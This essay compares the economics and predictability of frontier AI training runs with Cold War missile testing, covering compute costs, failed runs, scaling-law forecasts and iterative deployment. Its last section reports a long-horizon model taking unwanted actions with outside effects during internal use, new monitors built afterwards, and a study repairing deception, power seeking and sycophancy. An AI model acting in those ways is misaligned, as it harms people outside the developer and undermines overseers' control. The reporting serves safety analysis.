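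Epoch checked its $490 million estimate for Grok 4 by a second method, adding chip depreciation to the cost of power, and got the same answer. The two methods don't always agree this well. Cottier and colleagues had found that estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice those based on owned hardware. Electricity was a small part of Grok 4's bill, between $25 million and $62 million at Epoch's assumed prices.

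Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. It costs more per operation because the model has to generate many answers, which chips do less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If half the operations in a run of Grok 4's size were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the cost would rise from $800 million to $1.8 billion.

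A leading model can also cost much less to train than Grok 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released four weeks after Grok 4, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would cost about $106 million at 35 percent utilization and $2 an hour. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests of ability, and Grok 4 scored 147. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the index for 84 days in 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train".

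Reaching a given level of ability also gets cheaper over time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which a Chinese company released in April 2026, scores slightly above Grok 4 but took about one fiftieth as many operations to train, which would cost about $16 million on the same assumptions. A developer whose expensive run fails can hope to reach the same level for less money a year later, though its competitors will have better models by then.

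### Spending before the final run

Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's research and development (R&D) computing goes to final training runs. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on R&D computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because that spending comes before a model's release, Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later. They converted each model's training operations into dollars with the formula above. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization, price and any unpublished operation counts.

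They compared the results with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI. Each dollar amount in the last column is the share multiplied by the total.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

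Most of the money went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models the companies never released. The missile programs also spent most of their money on things other than flights. At the hypothetical price of $2 million each, the 231 missiles the Air Force had launched by May 1961 would have cost about 7 percent of the $7 billion it had committed.

These shares are rough estimates. OpenAI's total comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI spread its research computing costs over two years, so it counted a reported $1 billion as $2 billion. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion, the share for final runs would rise to 12 percent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of training its video model Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.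 Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments.

The study also measures spending rather than operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If final runs reached 35 percent utilization and everything else 20 percent, the 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs would account for about 16 percent of its operations.

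Denain and Wu count only the runs that produced released models, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with missiles. A full-scale run whose model was never released falls into the other 90 percent of spending, together with experiments that cost a few thousand dollars. The study therefore shows that final runs are a small part of the spending, but it can't show how much developers lost on large failures.

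One run can still be a large part of a developer's budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or 8 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024. A Falcon 1 sold for about 7 percent of what Musk had invested in SpaceX, and a $2 million missile would have been 0.03 percent of the Air Force's program. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's figure is for one year and the others cover whole programs, but it suggests that an AI developer in 2024 could afford fewer failures than the Air Force.

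Budgets have since grown faster than the cost of a training run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. If the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold a year, the share of Anthropic's spending taken up by a failed run shrinks by about 40 percent a year. But some of that spending pays for serving customers, and the company can't easily divert it to research.

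### How often developers can try again

Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its index. GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Epoch counts even a tiny improvement as a change of leader, so a stricter rule would give longer intervals. New versions kept coming after June, and by mid-November Epoch had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

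These models came from several companies, but individual companies also release often. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, releasing a new version about every seven weeks (5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5). Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus, from 4 to 4.8, in just over a year.

A new version of a model doesn't always require new pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A developer can instead improve a model it has already pretrained through post-training. Companies seldom disclose which they have done, so a new version number is weak evidence of whether they pretrained a new model.

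Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 suggest how much cheaper post-training can be. OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, were probably built on GPT-4o and its smaller version. Epoch assumed that training them took 1 to 30 percent as much computation as training those base models. It put GPT-4o at between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Even at 10 percent utilization, the extra training would have cost between $600,000 and $84 million. A developer could therefore have tried several versions for the price of training GPT-4.5 once.

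Post-training has become more expensive since then. At Grok 4's launch, xAI presented the model as having used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. So a release every seven weeks doesn't prove that each attempt was cheap.

Large pretraining runs are slower. A run like the one for GPT-4.5 takes 90 to 165 days, so a company with one suitable group of chips could complete two to four a year with no pauses between them. The planners of the first Saturn launch pad expected four or five launches a year, and Atlas flew eight times in the first half of 1959 alone. Pretraining runs for very large models are therefore at least as infrequent as launches in those programs, but post-training gives a developer many more chances to correct what it has built.

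Chips are scarce, so more money doesn't immediately buy more training runs, just as it wouldn't immediately buy more missile tests at a fully booked range. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had. The company treats its chips as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides them between research and customers. It can rent extra capacity at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

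The shortage also raises the cost of a failed run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in nearly $7. If a $500 million run used chips that could have served customers at the same rate, the company would have given up about $3.4 billion in revenue. This is an upper limit, since additional customers would probably pay less than the average, and new models attract customers.

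### Returning to a checkpoint

A fault during a training run usually destroys very little. One well-documented early case is OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 chips over about two months and described in a 2022 paper. Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they replaced more than 100 machines. Each restart resumed from the last saved checkpoint.

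Meta also published the engineers' logbook, which records a different problem, sudden and lasting rises in OPT-175B's loss. Developers track loss, a measure of the model's error, because it should fall during training. The engineers were able to continue the run after some of these rises by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model.

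By 2024 Meta had automated most of this work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its paper on a later and much larger model, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. The run stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops, and engineers had to intervene heavily only three times. The chips still did useful work more than 90 percent of the time.

At $2 per chip-hour, that group of chips cost about $33,000 an hour. Losing a tenth of the 54 days would have cost about $4.2 million, or roughly $9,000 per interruption. The Air Force could lose a whole missile to one failed part. After the Thor-Able exploded 73 seconds into its flight, engineers traced the failure to a bearing, but they could not replace it and resume the flight from that point.

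Checkpoints are less effective on larger groups of chips, because failures are more frequent. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be unexpectedly interrupted about every half hour. Meta lost at most 17 minutes per interruption. If each interruption still took that long, the larger run would lose roughly a third of its time, or more than $150 million of a $500 million run. Developers with the largest clusters therefore have to save and restore models much faster, or keep training on the chips that still work.

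A subtler fault costs more the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose a run costs $500 million and lasts 100 days, and corrupted data damages the model. If engineers notice within a day, they lose about $5 million by returning to a checkpoint from before the damage, provided they kept one. If they notice after three weeks, they lose $105 million. Measurements during training are therefore more useful to AI developers than telemetry was to missile engineers, who could use it only to prevent the next failure.

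### A run that finishes and disappoints

Going back to a checkpoint can't fix a badly planned run. If a model has too little good data, an unsuitable design or a setting that was wrong from the start, it can train smoothly and still not be much better than its predecessor.

In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for a model it called Orion. Each took months and fell short of what the researchers hoped for. The newspaper put the computing cost of a six-month run at around $500 million. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers that July, after introducing a cheaper model.

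Meta had a similar experience with Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models. It announced Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. If Meta trained Behemoth on the 30 trillion words and word fragments reported for Llama 4 as a whole, the run needed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed Meta reported, that would take 37 million chip-hours and cost $74 million at $2 per chip-hour.

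In both cases the reports rely on unnamed people inside the companies, and neither company has published an account of what went wrong. Even so, the reports make it likely that developers have spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on single runs that disappointed them. That is far more than any plausible price for an Atlas, and in Orion's case more than the price of a Saturn V in 1960s dollars.

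Even so, the developer keeps more than the Air Force kept after an explosion. OpenAI could sell access to GPT-4.5. Meta trained Maverick, a smaller model that it did release, partly by having it learn from Behemoth's outputs. A disappointing model is closer to a missile that flies but lands short of its target, which Gerrity would have counted as a partial success. A developer can also train such a model further, whereas a missile that lands short cannot be reused. The developer risks losing its whole investment only if the model has no use or if the developer decides it is too dangerous to release.

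The delay caused by a failed run may cost more than the computation. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $230 million a week. If a disappointing run set the company back by 13 weeks, this spending would total about $3 billion over that time. Most of the work would continue and keep its value, but if a fifth were wasted, the loss would be about $600 million. Thirteen weeks is also nearly twice as long as the typical model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index.

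A disappointing model is easier to examine than a failed missile, but the cause is harder to isolate. Developers can study the finished model and every saved checkpoint for as long as they like, and can restart from a checkpoint to see whether a different setting would have helped. A missile's first fault often hid all the later ones, whereas a model that finishes training can reveal many weaknesses at once. But a model that is worse than expected has no broken part to find. Its developers may have changed the data, the design and the size together, and separating their effects at full scale would mean paying for the run again. They therefore look for the cause in smaller runs, using scaling laws to estimate how well the large one should have performed.

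## How developers predict a large training run from small ones

Developers of large models have said they can't find the best settings by trial and error at full scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such a model can usually be trained only once, so it is critical to estimate good settings beforehand. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it built a training system that behaves predictably at every size because extensive tuning of the model itself was not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's.

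These statements are the best evidence that AI developers predict how a large training run will go because testing at that scale is expensive. Like the missile developers, they run cheaper tests first, in this case small proxy runs, and base their calculations on the results.

### Extrapolating the loss

A scaling law for a model's loss usually has two parts. One is a floor that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model couldn't always tell which word comes next. The other is the reducible loss, which shrinks by a constant factor each time the computation grows tenfold. If *k* is that factor and *n* is the number of tenfold increases, then

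loss = floor + (reducible loss of the small run) × *k*ⁿ.

Suppose a developer takes the floor to be 1.70 and makes two proxy runs. The reducible loss is 0.80 after 10²² operations and 0.64 after 10²³, so *k* is 0.64 ÷ 0.80, or 0.8. The developer can then fill in the rest of this table without training another model. The losses are invented, and the costs assume 35 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, as before.

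| Operations | Reducible loss | Total loss | Cost of run | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.80 | 2.50 | $16,000 | Proxy run |
| 10²³ | 0.64 | 2.34 | $160,000 | Proxy run |
| 10²⁴ | 0.51 | 2.21 | $1.6 million | Calculation |
| 10²⁵ | 0.41 | 2.11 | $16 million | Calculation |
| 10²⁶ | 0.33 | 2.03 | $160 million | Calculation |

The two proxy runs together cost $176,000, about 0.1 percent of the price of the large run. If the true factor were 0.82, the large run would end at 2.06 instead of the predicted 2.03, and if it were 0.78, the run would end at 2.00. In both cases, the forecast would be less than 2 percent off, mainly because the floor makes up most of the total.

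The small percentage is a little misleading, because a forecast can be within 2 percent of the actual loss and still greatly overstate what the developer gets for its money. In this example, the developer expected to reach a loss of 2.06 with about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $58 million. A run that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach 2.06 costs $100 million more than that.

Published laws describe somewhat faster progress than the example. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys them and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report an exponent of about 0.05. At that exponent, the whole loss falls by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 6 percent between the two proxy runs in the example.

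### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made this kind of prediction for GPT-4 by fitting a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to the results of smaller models trained in the same way. None of them used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's early results, and says it was very close to the final loss. Outsiders can't check this in detail because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and published each model's computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

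Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is to customers, so OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A pass rate can stay near zero in small models and then climb steeply, which makes it hard to extrapolate directly. OpenAI instead took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and found that its average size shrank by a roughly constant factor each time computation rose by a given factor.

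A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, so the natural logarithm of its pass rate is −4.6. If each tenfold increase in computation halves that logarithm, three increases take it to −2.3, −1.15 and −0.58, which correspond to pass rates of 10, 32 and 56 percent. The logarithm follows a simple rule throughout, even though the pass rate seems to leap.

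OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method required every small model to solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because there is no pass rate to extrapolate if the small models never solve a problem.

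OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse than they did.

### Settings that carry over

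Before a run starts, developers have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. A bad choice can waste the run, and settings that work well for a small model may work badly for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this with a simple image-recognition network. When its width (roughly, the number of units in each layer) grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten. The large network trained very badly at the small network's best rate.

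The paper illustrates the problem using sums of random numbers. The sum of 100 random numbers, each about equally likely to be 1 or −1, is typically around 10 in size. The sum of 10,000 is typically around 100, so a multiplier that keeps the first sum at a useful size will be ten times too large for the second. Dividing each sum by the square root of the count brings both to about the same size, so the same multiplier works for both.

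Something similar happens inside a neural network, where each unit adds up signals from many others. The paper's method rescales the starting values and learning rates of different layers according to the network's width, so that each layer changes by a similar amount during training at any width. The best settings then stay nearly the same as the model grows, so developers can find them on a small model and copy them to a large one.

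The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers tuned a proxy model with about 40 million parameters, which took 7 percent as much computing as training the large model. The large model then performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model of twice its size. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained their model with more precise arithmetic, after numerical problems had repeatedly ruined the run. They also mistakenly used a different design when they reran the original.

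A smaller experiment on translation gives better evidence. For the same computation, the researchers could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. Searching on the small model improved the typical result only slightly, from 35.00 to 35.33 on a standard translation score, but it raised the 25th percentile from 33.62 to 35.27. When they copied settings to the full model without the rescaling, training diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control.

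Tuning on a proxy saves more as the final run gets more expensive, because the proxy can stay the same size. Trying 64 combinations of settings directly on the $160 million run in the earlier example would cost about $10 billion. But according to the paper, settings that keep a model from memorizing its training data probably won't transfer from the proxy, because they depend on how much data there is.

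### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favored larger models. They advised a developer with ten times as much computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers followed this advice, and most large models of the next two years, whatever their size, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

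Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They analyzed the results in three ways and concluded each time that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. With a thousandfold increase in computation, both would grow about 32 times, whereas the old rule called for a model about 166 times larger and 6 times as much text.

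DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, but made Chinchilla a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
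| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 percent of a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 percent for Gopher, and did better on almost every other test. It was also cheaper to use because it was smaller.

The earlier advice went wrong partly because of how Kaplan's team ran its small experiments. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, which improves the model. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one that has finished a shorter schedule on the same amount of text, so these measurements made training on less text look worse than it was. The team's models were also mostly very small, many of them under 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

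For two years, developers based some of the world's largest training runs on a faulty extrapolation. They probably didn't notice because the models still trained smoothly and outperformed smaller ones. Like Titan before Ramo-Wooldridge improved its trajectory, Gopher worked, but not as well as it could have. Ramo-Wooldridge found the improvement by calculation, whereas Hoffmann's team needed hundreds of small training runs and then a full-size one to confirm the result.

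Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs to test the new rule against, and they warned that the bend in their data might mean they were still recommending overly large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed budget. Many developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more text per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run for customers.

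### From loss to abilities

A model with a lower loss is generally more capable, but the loss doesn't show which abilities will improve. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters to within 0.7 percent, using 1/300 of the computation needed to train it. They also predicted performance on a set of practical tasks, to within 0.05 percent in one case and 3.6 percent in another. This took more computation, about a twentieth of what the large run used.

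Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the same data one task at a time. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse, or got better and then worse. Others showed no trend, too much noise to be useful, or a sudden jump. An average over many tasks can be much smoother than the individual results, so both studies can be right. A developer can therefore predict whether a new model will be better overall more reliably than whether it will be able to do a particular task.

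Some of the irregular tasks may become predictable with better measurements. The models in these studies were small by commercial standards, and a task that is too hard for all of them will show no trend. Lourie and colleagues also found that results can depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, one team's models improved steadily while another's improved and then got worse, although the teams used some of the same training text. In another case, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training collections seemed better.

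Sudden improvements are the hardest to foresee from proxy runs. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks, performance starts to improve only after the loss falls below a threshold. Suppose that threshold is 2.10 for some task in the earlier example. The proxy runs end at 2.50 and 2.34, so both models would do no better than guessing. If the large model's loss followed the same curve, it would cross the threshold after about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of its total. The developer could predict the final loss of 2.03 almost perfectly and still have no warning of the new ability.

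### Reinforcement learning

Developers have less experience predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which now takes up a large part of some training budgets. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large systematic attempt, which used more than 400,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost more than $800,000, but the chips were newer and probably cost more per hour.

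They tracked the share of mathematics problems that a model solved. This can't rise above 100 percent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (largest possible gain) ÷ (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the computation used so far, *M* is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and the results from there to 100,000 followed it closely. A larger model also stayed close to its curve when they extended its run from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours.

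This is much less ambitious than the forecast for GPT-4. The researchers extrapolated to two or nearly three times the computation, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 10,000, and they predicted the rest of a run from its own beginning instead of predicting a large model from small ones. A forecast may also look accurate because the curve has nearly stopped rising. Suppose a model starts by solving 20 percent of problems and can eventually reach 60 percent, with *M* at 10,000 chip-hours and *B* at 1. It will solve 53 percent after 50,000 chip-hours and 56 percent after 100,000. A developer who predicted no improvement between those two points would be wrong by only 3 percentage points.

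The method is more useful for choosing between ways of training. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods improved quickly at first but leveled off at a lower success rate, so a developer who compared methods only after a short run could pick the wrong one. Using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. When they repeated their final method three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 points, so the 9-point gain was much larger than the variation between runs. But the predictions worked only for methods that stayed stable, and some became unstable after 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours.

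Khatri's team mainly tested the models on problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar predictions on other kinds of tasks. The team fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The predictions were reliable in mathematics but much less so in coding and planning.

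They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of computation improves the model by the same amount. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly along the simpler curve, while a model trained on mathematics and coding began to level off. At step 200, a developer could not have told from the fit whether a model would keep improving or level off.

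Reinforcement learning on one subject also had unpredictable effects on others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models from different companies on the same mathematics problems, and on many unrelated tasks one improved while the other got worse. These experiments were also much smaller than frontier runs. The longest run by Khatri's team used 100,000 chip-hours, whereas Epoch AI estimates 246 million for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning may therefore be the least predictable part of an expensive run.

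### How small a proxy can be

Developers could do a lot of research for little money if very small models gave reliable predictions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that such models can, but that it takes more work than most researchers put in. They estimated scaling laws from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, some of which train in under an hour on a single chip. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately.

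Small models need this many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came reasonably close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A developer would need 37 attempts at the smaller size, and 10 at the larger, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such combination. The extra attempts still take little compute compared with a large run. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. On the same assumption, 256 attempts at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters would together use about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run.

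The floor is harder to estimate. In the earlier example, the developer assumed a floor of 1.70 because two losses aren't enough to calculate it. Floors of 1.60 and 1.80 would also fit the two proxy runs, and would give similar predicted losses at 10²⁶ operations, 2.01 and 2.05. At 10³⁰ operations, the predictions would be 1.79 and 1.89, a large difference when the remaining improvements are small. Lourie's team found the same problem in real data. When they repeated their estimates with different samples of 128 runs at each size, the floor varied widely, and predictions far beyond those sizes depended mostly on it.

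This affected a decision about where to place the normalization layer, which keeps the signals inside a network at a manageable size. The researchers compared two arrangements. The one that did worse in small models appeared to overtake the other eventually if they let each have its own floor, but it never caught up if they assumed a common floor. They preferred the arrangement that was better within the range they had tested and easier to tune, rather than rely on the distant extrapolation. They also limited their method to changes in a model's design, because changing the training data can alter which abilities a model has at a given loss.

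For these reasons, the 0.1 percent in the worked example looks too low. It covers only one forecast, made after a developer has settled on a design, a set of data and good hyperparameters. Finding those takes many more runs, which helps explain why final runs made up such a small share of OpenAI's research computing.

### Wind tunnels and theory

Proxy runs are similar to wind tunnel tests, in which an aircraft designer measures the forces on a small model and uses them to calculate the forces on the full-size aircraft. Calculating the large run's results is a form of prior analysis, but the numbers it uses come from training small models. Because most of the effort and money goes into those small runs, the method is mainly a form of cheaper testing, like the captive firings and scale models of the missile programs.

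Engineers could calculate Titan's trajectory from the laws of motion and measurements of the missile's weight and thrust. AI developers have no comparable laws for calculating a new model's loss. They didn't know the floor or the factor for their models until they had trained some, and when Kaplan's team trained its small models in a misleading way, there was no independent theory to show that the answer was wrong.

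Predicting a large run from small ones also takes theory. A wind tunnel is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know how size, air speed and viscosity combine, because air may flow differently around a small wing than around a large one. AI developers similarly need to know what to hold constant and what to measure. *Tensor Programs V* reports that training diverged when settings were copied to a larger model without rescaling, and it derives the rescaling from a mathematical theory of infinitely wide networks. Hoffmann and colleagues included a minimum loss in their formula because theory suggested that even an ideal model couldn't predict text perfectly. OpenAI could predict programming ability only after it chose to measure the logarithm of the pass rate.

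This objection is strongest for hyperparameters, where the theory came first and developers used it to choose settings. Even there, the researchers relied on experiments alone to show that settings carry over between models of different depths. The method is useful only if the best settings stop changing while the model is still small, even though the model keeps improving as it grows. The researchers found in experiments that this happens, but could not explain why.

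The theory for abilities is much less developed. Khatri's team chose an S-shaped curve largely because it gave more stable fits than the simpler alternative. A year later, Cheng's team derived both curves from a mathematical model in which training makes a system more likely to choose reasoning strategies it already has. The derivation covers only a limited stretch of training, and developers can't use it to predict when progress will level off. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues called for a theory of when scaling is predictable, and no later work has fully provided one.

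The high cost of a large run has therefore made AI developers much better at learning from small ones, but they still need trial and error. It has also made them depend on quantities that they can already measure in small models. Developers need at least a few results to fit a scaling law, whereas an engineer can draw a fault tree for an accident that has never happened.

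## Whether fear of a wasted run leads to analysis of dangerous behaviour

When a missile exploded, the Air Force lost it, so fixing the fault could both save money and prevent an accident. An AI model with dangerous tendencies may still work and sell well, and the people it harms may have had no part in training it. In that case, the developer recovers the cost of the training run by releasing the model and loses money by withholding it.

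### Who pays for the failure

Suppose a training run costs $500 million, the finished model has a one in ten chance of some dangerous tendency, and an analysis done beforehand would certainly reveal it. If the developer considers only its own money, the most it would pay for this analysis depends on what it would do with a dangerous model.

| What the developer would do with a dangerous model | Value of the analysis to the developer |
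|---|---|
| Scrap it and pay for another run | $50 million |
| Repair it by post-training for $20 million | $2 million |
| Release it unrepaired | Nothing |

If the unrepaired model would do $5 billion of harm to other people, the analysis is worth $500 million to them, ten times the highest figure in the table.

The last row is oversimplified, because a developer can also bear some of the harm its model causes. Customers may leave, courts may award damages, and a misbehaving model may damage the developer's own systems. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so if the harm is large enough, most of it falls on others.

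Once training is over, the $500 million is gone whatever the developer decides, but withholding the model means paying for a replacement and waiting months for it. So although an expensive run gives a developer a reason to look for dangers before training, it also gives a reason to play them down afterwards. Fear of wasting the money leads to analysis of dangerous behaviour only if something else, such as a law, a customer or the company's own rules, would keep a dangerous model off the market.

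### Finding faults in use

Some developers favor iterative deployment, in which they give a model to a few users, watch what it does, fix the faults and then widen access. This works like fly-fix-fly in missile development, except that the test does not destroy the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for this approach, based on experience with a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately.

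OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards after seeing those failures. The account better supports OpenAI's other point, that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. It also shows the weakness of the approach, because some of the unwanted actions had effects outside the company before anyone stopped the model.

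The financial argument for iterative deployment is that repairs are cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship program, supports this for some faults. In the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

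For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, and received a score. On each of three to five public tests, the evaluator measured what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the training had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

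For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also beat the original model on a test that the agents hadn't worked towards. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers, who had contributed ideas for seven of the ten problems. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

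The repairs cost very little, about $1,100 per problem, excluding the literature review and the scoring. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 at the study's figure of about $4 an hour per agent, and 150 half-hour training runs cost another $150 at $2 per chip-hour.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a developer's real task, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65 percent on a set of simulated audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

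These results apply to faults that a developer can already measure. The team chose only problems that had public tests and on which the small model had clear room to improve. They didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now add much of a model's ability. The repairs also lowered scores for following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

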